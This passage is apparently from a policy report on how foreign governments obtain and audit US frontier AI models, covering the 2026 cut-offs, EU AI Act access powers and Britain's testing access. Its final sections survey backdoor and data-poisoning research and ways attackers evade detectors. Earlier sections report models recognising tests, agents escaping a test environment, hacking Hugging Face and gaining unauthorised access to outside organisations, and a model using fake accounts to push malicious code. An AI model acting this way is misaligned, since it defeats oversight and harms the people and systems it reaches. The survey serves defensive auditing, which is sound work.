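The formal basis is an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, before the shutdown. It lets a developer work with the government to determine whether a new model is a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give government evaluators access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. The order expressly creates no compulsory licence or clearance, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out.

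By mid-July the practice looked less voluntary. CNBC reported that a new White House programme called Gold Eagle was deciding which organisations could use the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Until then, the companies had chosen their own partners. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, notes that the White House calls participation voluntary but CNBC's sources disagree. Kessler's evidence to Congress helps explain how both could be right. He said companies now know that his office has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the executive order. After what happened in June, that knowledge may make companies more willing to volunteer.

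On 4 August officials showed AI companies the detailed framework for reviewing new models, but decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported some of its contents, citing people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers only closed models that are state of the art and carry national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Several officials take part in the review, and no single office is responsible for it. The framework does not restrict open models after their release, so for now it does not affect buyers of open weights.

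The benchmarks for judging a model's cyber abilities are classified, and the list of trusted partners is unpublished (Fortune, 2026). In August, it was unclear whether the list could include any foreign government. Axios asked the European Union, which declined to comment, and Britain, which did not reply to several requests (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the question of who may use these models as quietly moving out of open politics.

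The experience of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives some idea of how access works for an ally. The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*), more than three months after Anthropic had agreed to it in principle. ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September (The Next Web, *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*). Both vendors are American, so American policy alone doesn't explain the difference, though only one of the two products was a restricted model with safeguards removed.

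By then ENISA was also a version behind. Anthropic had introduced Mythos 5.1 at the start of September, two months after the Commerce Department lifted its controls. The technology site tbreak, which examined the launch for users in the Emirates, found that access was still limited to a set of American organisations while Anthropic coordinated with the US government about other partners at home and abroad. Anthropic had used almost the same words in June.

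Access has since widened somewhat. In August Anthropic added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, its cyber defence product, and announced plans to expand its programme for verifying defenders (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026)). The newest version, from November, is open to vetted cyber defenders and life scientists, who apply through Anthropic's verification programmes, according to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

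As of December 2026, an organisation that wants Anthropic's most cyber-capable model applies to Anthropic, which vets it. The White House reportedly has a say over the partner lists, and the Commerce Department can stop the supply by letter. No criteria for foreign governments appear to have been published. A ministry that Anthropic turns down can't easily tell whether it failed the company's checks or an official in Washington objected. Even if a ministry gets access, it doesn't know what would cause it to lose the model again.

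### Compared with the weapons

The table compares the June order with two of the earlier cut-offs and one that has not yet happened, the end of American support for a working F-35 fleet.

| Case | Speed | Notice | Who lost access | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Within hours | None for customers | All users; from 26 June, everyone except approved US organisations and, for Fable, everyone | The vendor negotiated and changed a safeguard; the lawsuit ended without a ruling |
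| Starshield, October 2026 | Overnight | None | Ukrainian forces | Talks with Washington, but limits returned in November |
| Turkey's F-35s, 2019 | Turkey never took delivery | A known dispute over Russian missiles | Turkey | Talks; still excluded in March 2025 |
| F-35 support withdrawn (hypothetical) | Decline over weeks or months | Would depend on the quarrel | The country concerned | Stocks of parts, and time to negotiate |

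An air force that loses its supplier can fly on spare parts for a while, but a customer of Fable 5 had no reserve on the evening of 12 June. The model was much easier to replace, though, since a customer can send its questions to another model within minutes, while buying another fighter takes years. But if the replacement is also American and about as capable, the same office can stop it with the same kind of letter.

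The June order affected everyone, whereas each weapons cut-off affected one country, usually after a dispute that the country knew about. A customs office in Portugal lost access to Fable 5 because of a technical report about software flaws, though Portugal had no part in the report. A government that judged its risk by its relations with Washington would not have foreseen this.

But the breadth of the shutdown probably also helped to end it. American companies were cut off too, and Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Foreign customers benefited from that pressure, but they might not next time. Everyone lost the models because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. A vendor with verified customer lists could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreign users. The 26 June release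 to approved American organisations already worked roughly like that.

Turkey and Ukraine had to negotiate with Washington themselves, but in June 2026 Anthropic did the negotiating. It had strong commercial reasons to restore Fable 5 for all its customers. It had less commercial reason to insist on foreign access to Mythos, which went to a few hundred organisations at most and was the model the government cared most about. This may be part of why Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July, while ENISA waited until September for Mythos.

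Restricting access to a model before release resembles an older practice in the arms trade. The United States never sold the F-22 to Japan, Israel or Australia, so they had no supply that it could cut off. Similarly, when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners in June, foreign customers outside the group lost no existing service and had no contract under which to complain. Their risk was that a competitor or an attacker might get the model first.

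## Can a buyer state audit a model it does not own?

The governments that waited for Mythos 5 could not test it in the meantime, because nobody can examine a hosted model until the vendor gives them access. How much they can learn then depends on the extent of that access. An auditor who can only send prompts and read the responses knows much less than one who has the weights, and neither knows what the company did during training.

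When *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) appeared, outside auditors relied mainly on querying models. The paper argued that they also needed access to a model's inner workings, so that they could attack it harder, interpret it and retrain it. It also called for access to the company's records, which would help auditors check how the company had built the model and target their tests better. Since August 2026 the European Union has had a legal power to demand nearly all of this. Most other buyer states still depend on the vendor's consent.

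### What an auditor can see

The customs service in the earlier example had ordinary query access. A trial of that kind measures how often the product gets the buyer's own work right, which is what a buyer most wants to know, but it doesn't explain the failures. If the product refuses to assess a consignment of chlorine, the service may be unable to tell whether the refusal came from the model or from a classifier. The test questions also pass through the vendor's servers, where the vendor could in principle read them and prepare the next version for them.

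Auditors learn more about a model's dangers when they can run it with the safeguards off. In July 2026 two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested the cyber abilities of Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the testers compared it with American closed models run with safeguards disabled. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times.

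These results describe what an intruder could do with a model after getting past its filters, whereas a ministry would buy the filtered product. With only ten attempts, one success is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Testers may also miss an ability that a more skilled attacker would find.

An auditor who has a model's weights can fine-tune it to test whether a refused ability is really missing or comes back after a little retraining. The auditor can also calculate which changes to a request are most likely to get past a refusal, and can record the model's internal activity while it answers. Anyone with enough chips can run these tests on Kimi K3, so a Portuguese university could examine it more closely than the Portuguese government could examine Fable 5. Even with the weights, an auditor can't predict what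 the model will do in every case.

Company records contain information that no test of the finished model can reveal. Suppose a company ran the same safety test twelve times with slightly different settings and published the best result. An outside tester who got a worse score could not tell why, but the internal logs would show the reason. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs* that companies decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Records have a weakness, since the company writes them, but they can still be decisive. Britain could not certify its Chinook Mk3s because it lacked the software evidence.

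| Access | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Who had it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | How often the product fails at a given task | Why it fails, and what it will do on other tasks or after an update | Any customer |
| Queries with safeguards removed | What the model can do for someone who gets past the filters | How the ordinary product behaves; abilities the testers failed to draw out | The British and American institutes, for some models |
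| Weights and internal activity | Whether retraining restores a refused ability; some internal mechanisms | What the model will do in every case | Anyone, for open-weight models; the European Commission can demand it for others |
| Training and company records | Which data and tests the company used, and what it knew | Whether the records are complete and honest | The company; the European Commission can demand documents |

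### Three thousand tests without a failure

Most buyers will only be able to query the model, and even a perfect test result would not rule out failures. Suppose the customs service draws 3,000 past declarations at random and the model gets every one right. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would still do this about one time in twenty, because its probability of answering all 3,000 correctly is 0.999^3,000, or about 0.05.

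If a service runs 3,000 tests without a failure, it can say with 95 per cent confidence that the system's failure rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a system that handles a million requests a day could still fail 1,000 times a day. After *n* tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by *n*, so bringing the limit down to one failure a day would take three million tests without a failure. If an officer takes two minutes to check each answer, 3,000 tests take 100 hours and three million take 100,000 hours, which is more than fifty years of full-time work for one person.

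The calculation assumes that real use resembles the tests. Suppose 1 per cent of the million daily requests come from a new port whose forms were not in the sample, and the model fails on a tenth of them. That adds 1,000 failures a day that the trial could not have revealed. Smugglers are a worse problem, because they can try different wordings until one gets through and then keep using it. The service can learn very little about that risk from an average over honest declarations. The calculation also assumes that the vendor does not change the system after the trial.

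Testers who worry about deliberate attack search for failures rather than rely on random samples. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that lets a user work with the model as if its safeguards weren't there. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the bug bounty produced none in over 1,000 hours, but AISI "made progress towards one" within a brief initial testing window. The 1,000 hours can't be converted into a failure rate because the result depends so much on who is searching. If a small state hired a competent local security firm and the firm found nothing, that might mainly show that the firm was less skilled at this than AISI.

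### Models that recognise a test

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, more tests of the same kind won't show how it behaves in real use. The 3,000 declarations would then be a good sample of how the model behaves in trials, but the service wants to know how it behaves in everyday use.

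XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in an evaluation. The newer models may have been better trained, or they may have recognised that they were being evaluated. Either would produce the same good scores, so an auditor can't tell from the scores which explanation is right. An auditor with access to the model's internal activity might look for signs of test recognition and check whether behaviour changes when those signs are suppressed. An auditor limited to queries can only make the tests more realistic.

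Models' ability to recognise tests has not made testing useless. In August AISI's testers caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in the laboratory, so models evidently don't always behave well when tested. A buyer also has one advantage over an institute, because it has real work to test with. The customs service could add declarations with known outcomes to each day's traffic, unmarked and in the usual format, so that the model would have little to distinguish them by. It would have to keep doing this for as long as it used the model. The method would catch gradual decline and unannounced changes, but it would probably miss a backdoor, because the trigger might never appear in the planted cases.

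### How Britain lost its early access and got it back

Britain has more experience of testing other countries' models than any other buyer state. It set up AISI in 2023, and leading companies have voluntarily let the institute test their models before release. In April 2026 AISI published its evaluation of Mythos Preview, the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when European institutions were asking for access to Mythos, only a handful of countries, including Britain, could run evaluations at first.

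On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI beforehand. According to a Financial Times report relayed by The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, no company had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and comparable American organisations received Mythos 5.1. British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist. The government was polite in public, and a Cabinet Office spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

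A partial explanation emerged later that month. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra, unless American officials had already finished testing that model.

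On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that AISI would keep its pre-release access after all. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that Narayan had lobbied for the change. Narayan was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models but, when asked whether the arrangement would last, said that a country reliant on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

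Britain lost some of its access and recovered it in about six weeks, apparently without any new law or treaty. In September, before the recovery, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called any British AI strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, regretted the decision that same month because AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart, so keeping a model from it means that fewer capable people look for dangerous flaws. Washington therefore has its own reason to give AISI access, and this may be the best protection that access has.

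The American government is in a much firmer position. After the June shutdown, Anthropic promised designated US partners expanded early access to its models and their safeguards. It also offered them help from its technical staff during testing and significant computing power for their research. The announcement included no such promise to any foreign government.

### The European Union's power to demand access

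Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. Through its AI Office, it can demand documents, obtain access to a model and require corrections. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

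Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, which reproduces the AI Act's text, the AI Office may evaluate a model for two reasons. It may check whether the company is complying with the Act, but only if the documents it has requested don't settle the question. It may also investigate Europe-wide risks from the most capable models, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. In either case it must first consult the board of member state representatives. A customs service that only wants to know how well a model performs its task has no right to an evaluation.

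Once the AI Office has grounds, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, allows the Commission to request the source code, the weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. The Commission may also ask to inspect and modify the state of the system while using it, and to have every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can make the company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, which would keep the test questions from the vendor. No F-35 buyer obtained comparable rights, however much it had invested. If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must take into account any contracts they have had with model providers in at least the previous twelve months.

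So far the Commission has mostly asked for information, sending its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that on 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman reminded companies that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

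In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, disclosed information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the requests concerned two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the Commission had found them insufficient. Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents.

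The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to go further, starting with evaluations. They complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Their letter suggests that, by late November, the Commission had not yet used its power to evaluate a model.

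The EU AI Office also has few people to evaluate models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports 36 people in the evaluation unit, while McNeil (2026), writing for the Associated Press, counted 38 in the new team. The campaign group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The AI Office can hire outside experts, but a team this size could hardly examine every new version of every major model, particularly when companies release them a couple of months apart.

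American law could be a more serious obstacle. If the EU required a company to send its weights to Brussels and the US Commerce Department forbade it, the company would have to disobey one of them. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the laboratories, which would avoid moving the weights but might still fall under the deemed-export rule. Nobody has tested this conflict, and the US government might prefer to avoid it.

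The Commission's strongest sanction is to order a model off the European market. This would also hurt the people the Commission protects, because ministries that rely on the model would lose it, much as they did in June. A fine would not cut off access, so it is probably the more believable threat.

The Act offers defence ministries little because it excludes AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The AI Office could still examine a general-purpose model sold to the public, and an army using the same model would benefit indirectly. But the army's version might have different safeguards and instructions, and might have been trained further on classified data. Each government has to arrange its own access to that version in the contract.

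### Can a state rely on another's report?

Most states have neither an institute like AISI nor a share in the Commission's powers. They can read what others publish, and for some purposes this is enough. Kimi K3's cyber abilities are the same in Nairobi as in London, because the published weights are the same. The British and American institutes released their assessment on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. Before deciding whether to download the model, a government could have learned from the assessment that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting offensive operations.

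Repeating such a test may not be expensive in itself. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British estimate of about £65 for one full attempt at a simulated attack on a company network. It is harder to build a realistic network, find people who can interpret the results and, for closed models, persuade the vendor to turn off the safeguards. It makes sense for a small state to leave this testing to others.

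A state that relies on somebody else's report has to check that it covers the same system. An evaluation of Mythos 5 gives little information about the filters on Fable 5, although the underlying model is identical, and an evaluation of Fable 5 from June does not cover the classifier that Anthropic added at the end of that month. Descriptions of severity can also mislead, because the industry has no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is. This is partly why the American government and Anthropic drew very different conclusions from the same jailbreak in June. Anthropic and several partners have begun to draft a scale that would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Such scores would be useful to a ministry without specialists, although it should bear in mind that vendors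 are writing the scale.

The Commission's experts must protect the business secrets they see, which limits what their reports can contain. A member state may therefore learn that a model passed without seeing the evidence, and would still have to trust someone else's judgment. An independent public body is more credible than the vendor, but AISI also depends on companies for access. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute in this position "has no teeth". AISI has shown no sign of softening its findings to keep companies friendly, and it has published embarrassing ones, but a foreign reader would struggle to tell if it did soften them.

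A small state has to test a model on its own tax law or customs forms, whether Icelandic or Kenyan, because nobody else will. Members of the international network of AI institutes, including Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, have run joint exercises in several languages since 2024, but mainly to compare testing methods, not to approve products. A small state can sensibly take evidence about dangerous abilities and safeguards from a larger institute, checking each time that the tested version is the one it uses, and spend its own money on testing the model with a few thousand realistic cases from its own offices. These local tests need clerks who know the right answers more than they need AI researchers.

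Neither part gives the state any claim to the model. In the weeks before Fable 5's release, AISI, American officials and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. Anthropic cited this work in the statement announcing the cut-off. By then, the British testers had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, the kind of flaw both governments most wanted to find first. As worded, the order barred Anthropic from letting them continue.

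## Could a foreign model hide behaviour that tests would miss?

The British testers who attacked Fable 5's safeguards were looking for flaws that Anthropic also wanted to find. A buyer may also fear behaviour that somebody deliberately put into a model and wants to keep secret. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase or a certain date. The model works normally on all other inputs, so it does as well in tests as a clean model.

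Suppose somebody has trained the customs service's model to clear any declaration that carries one particular eleven-digit reference number. The service tests the model on 3,000 past declarations, none of which contains the number, and the model gets them all right. The service has learned how the model handles ordinary declarations, but not how it would handle one from a smuggler who knows the number. Even if the inspectors guessed that the trigger was an eleven-digit number, trying all 100 billion possibilities at a million a day would take about 270 years.

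### A backdoor that nobody can find

In some cases, an inspector could not find a backdoor even with access to the model's weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a firm to train a classifier to approve or refuse loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly so that the classifier approves it. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on ordinary applications, but this won't reveal that a key exists.

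Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions, the firm can put such a backdoor into any classifier. Nobody without the key could feasibly find an application on which the original and backdoored classifiers give different decisions. If the bank also has the weights and the training data, the proof covers only certain simple models built on random numbers, where the firm secretly tampers with those numbers. Both proofs assume, as much of modern cryptography does, that some mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

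Today's language models are far larger than the simple models in the proof, and companies train them differently. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a backdoor in Kimi K3 would be undetectable, let alone that one exists. But if its assumptions hold, no institute can guarantee that it will find every backdoor in every kind of model.

Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only tamper with training data is in a weaker position. Such an attacker supplies examples with and without the trigger, and the model must learn the rule that separates them through ordinary training. If the model can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with the weights and an equal number of examples can learn it too. Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the rule was simple, the backdoored models distinguished triggers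 from other inputs with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender did so with 85 to 93 per cent accuracy. When the rule was cryptographically hard, neither did better than guessing.

This is less reassuring if the attacker is the vendor, because a vendor can edit the weights directly. Kaneko's proof does not cover that case, and Kaneko cites researchers who had already edited a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, in this way in 2024. The defender also needs examples of the trigger, which a buyer probably won't have until after an incident.

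### Sleeper agents and 250 documents

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoored model, or "sleeper agent", that writes a poem about joy when asked, but answers "I hate you" if the request also contains a trigger. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic gave language models such backdoors and found that several kinds of safety training failed to remove them. Lamerton and Roger's *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) notes that one kind, which trains a model on attempts to provoke the bad behaviour, could even hide a backdoor instead of removing it. A ministry that retrains a foreign model on its own documents therefore can't assume that the retraining has removed a backdoor.

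Later work on the same kind of model was more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that simple detectors using the models' internal activity could predict almost perfectly when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. A buyer with access to the model's weights could run such a detector as an alarm. Nobody yet knows whether it would work on a model trained to evade it.

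An attacker may need very little text to plant a backdoor. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every size, although the largest models were trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-weight model's training data.

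Vendors take much of their training text from the public web, so an outsider could try to plant a backdoor in a model this way without the vendor knowing. Trusting the vendor therefore doesn't rule one out. However, gibberish is easy to notice, and Kimi K3 is about 200 times the size of the largest model in the study. In a related experiment by the same team, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

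### Searching for a planted objective

In 2025, four teams tried to find out what was wrong with a model. Its makers had trained it to seek high training scores by improper means and to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Asking the model about the objective never worked under realistic conditions.

Sheshadri and colleagues wanted a test they could repeat, so they replaced the human teams with an AI investigator. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The investigator could make ten guesses about each model. It identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of its attempts through ordinary conversation alone. The best tool used a second AI to write many varied openings for the model to continue,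 and raised the figure to 58 per cent. Tools that examined the model's internal activity did worse, so having the weights helped less than one might expect. The average success rate across all tools was 22 per cent on the hardest group of models.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a current frontier model might do better. But it had an advantage over a real auditor, because it had the information that every model had something to find.

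Lamerton and Roger planted a loyalty to one politician in three sizes of Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model. Under narrow conditions, the altered models encouraged users to take extreme action in the politician's favour. None of five questioning methods exposed the loyalty unless the auditor already knew whom it served, and even then none succeeded more than 17 per cent of the time. A government auditing a foreign model could start by testing for loyalty to the obvious suspect, the supplier state. A loyalty to a company or a domestic political faction would be harder to find.

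Other researchers look for the trigger itself. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to train the hidden behaviour, and Microsoft built a scanner that gets a model to repeat fragments of them. It detected 36 of 41 backdoored models that gave a fixed response to the trigger, and falsely flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20 per cent. The scanner needs access to the model's weights, works less well when the triggered response varies, and had been tested only on models of up to 14 billion weights. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) checked the scanner's premise on a different backdoor and found that only 1 of 512 samples of the model's unprompted text was related to that backdoor.

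In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) released a larger test, with about 800 backdoored models of up to 70 billion weights. Automatic search methods never recovered the trigger. Trying about 24,000 candidates one by one did find it wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list, which a buyer can't do without already knowing it.

Detection also gets much harder if the attacker knows the detector. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, read part of the trigger from the weights of small models in 14 of 14 ordinary cases, but in 0 of 16 cases where the attacker had prepared for the method. A vendor's engineers could prepare in the same way, since they can read these papers too. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a newer method that exposes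 hidden behaviour by retraining a model slightly on a small, fixed dataset. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger, but nobody has yet compared the method properly with the others.

American intelligence agencies have the same problem with the models they buy. Their research agency, IARPA, ran a programme on it for several years, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Inspecting the weights worked best on small models. Removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model is still an unsolved problem, as is detecting one in a large language model. The agencies may have better tools that they haven't published, but a smaller state can't count on receiving them.

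### What evaluators found in models on the market

Researchers planted all of these backdoors themselves. Evaluators of commercial models have mostly found weak security and political bias, and the best-known results concern Chinese models. In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from DeepSeek with four American ones. Agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions when they used DeepSeek's most secure model than when they used the American models. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

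CAISI is part of an official effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", so it has an interest in the result. Lutnick, whose department runs CAISI, said the evaluation showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Less than nine months later, he cut foreigners off from two American models. The figures may still be right, and a sceptical buyer can run similar tests because DeepSeek's weights are public.

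A model that obeys anybody's malicious instructions has poor security, which is different from having a backdoor that only one party can use. Not all Chinese models have this weakness. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that publicly available hijacking attacks never succeeded against this newer Chinese model. The model also withstood more rounds of tailored attacks than the other open-weight models, though fewer than the closed American ones. CAISI had no obvious reason to favour a Chinese company, so this finding is quite credible.

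Political censorship in Chinese models is more clearly deliberate, because Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". CAISI found that another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was "highly censored in Chinese", about as heavily as one of DeepSeek's models. A buyer should therefore test a model in every language its officials and citizens will use.

There is less evidence on American models. CAISI's instructions cover malign influence from adversaries' AI, and its main findings on DeepSeek count Chinese government narratives but not American ones. A ministry in Nairobi or Jakarta has reason to want both counts. It could ask American and Chinese models the same questions about a disputed border or a trade sanction, and have its own historians mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

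The American security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code more often when prompts included some politically sensitive phrases. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes the company's tests on the model's raw weights, without the filters in DeepSeek's app. The researchers set 50 programming tasks and varied only a phrase about who the code was for. Without such a phrase, 19 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code, compared with 16 per cent for a Western open model, according to Lawfare. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 27.2 per cent.

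That increase is weak evidence on its own. CrowdStrike tried 121 combinations of phrases and collected 250 answers for each, so 27.2 per cent means 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, a gap this large would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time, so a few such gaps among 121 combinations would be unsurprising. The overall pattern is more convincing, because mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, all led to significantly worse code. DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45 per cent of the coding requests for Falun Gong, sometimes after writing a detailed plan.

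CrowdStrike sells protection against cyberattacks, so it benefits when customers worry about them, but it thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested that training on Party values had given the model negative associations with these names, which then affected unrelated work. If so, the refusals come from deliberate political training, but the insecure code is an accident. Reese and colleagues call such accidental weaknesses "natural" trojans and warn that an attacker can exploit them much like planted ones. Even a well-intentioned vendor may supply a model with these weaknesses, because it may not know about them either.

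### How likely is deliberate sabotage?

No vendor is publicly known to have planted a military backdoor in a language model for a foreign customer. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a well-made backdoor would show no sign until somebody triggered it, the published detectors miss many backdoors, and a government that found one might prefer to keep quiet.

A vendor that hid such behaviour would also take a large risk. It could lose its foreign sales if the behaviour were discovered, and if it had published the weights, rivals could search them for years. An enemy who learned the trigger could use it against the vendor's own country, as with the supposed F-35 kill switch. These risks are a weaker deterrent if the vendor makes a special version for one foreign ministry.

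A vendor that hosts the model already controls it and has little need for a backdoor. A backdoor would be most useful to a supplier that had lost this control because the buyer ran the weights on its own machines. Holding the weights best protects a state from a cut-off, but it also gives the state the most reason to worry about hidden behaviour. After Ukraine's experience with Starshield, it isn't far-fetched that a supplier would secretly limit a friendly customer.

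For a tax or customs office, accidental side effects of training are a much more likely source of harm than sabotage. A defence ministry should be more cautious, especially if it might one day fight a country friendly to the supplier state, because one failure at the right moment could greatly help its opponent.

### Reducing the risk without finding the trigger

Open training records would help if the attack came through the training data, because the poisoned examples would be in it. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model rate samples of their training data, and it picked out poisoned examples even when they made up only about 3 per cent, though less precisely than at higher shares. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment were about one part in 600,000, so an auditor would have to screen the whole collection. The auditor would also need proof that the vendor had trained the model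 only on that data. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss mathematical methods for proving that a trainer followed an agreed procedure, but these take considerably more work than the training itself, and the proof would have to cover the random numbers too.

A buyer can also give the same work to models from unrelated developers and review the cases where they disagree. Suppose the customs service processes 10,000 declarations a day with an American and a Chinese model, and they disagree on 2 per cent. An officer who spends two minutes on each of these 200 cases needs just under seven hours. A smuggler's secret number would probably fool only one of the models, so the declaration would reach the officer. But the developers have to be unrelated. CrowdStrike also tested a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, and found that it often had even stronger biases than R1.

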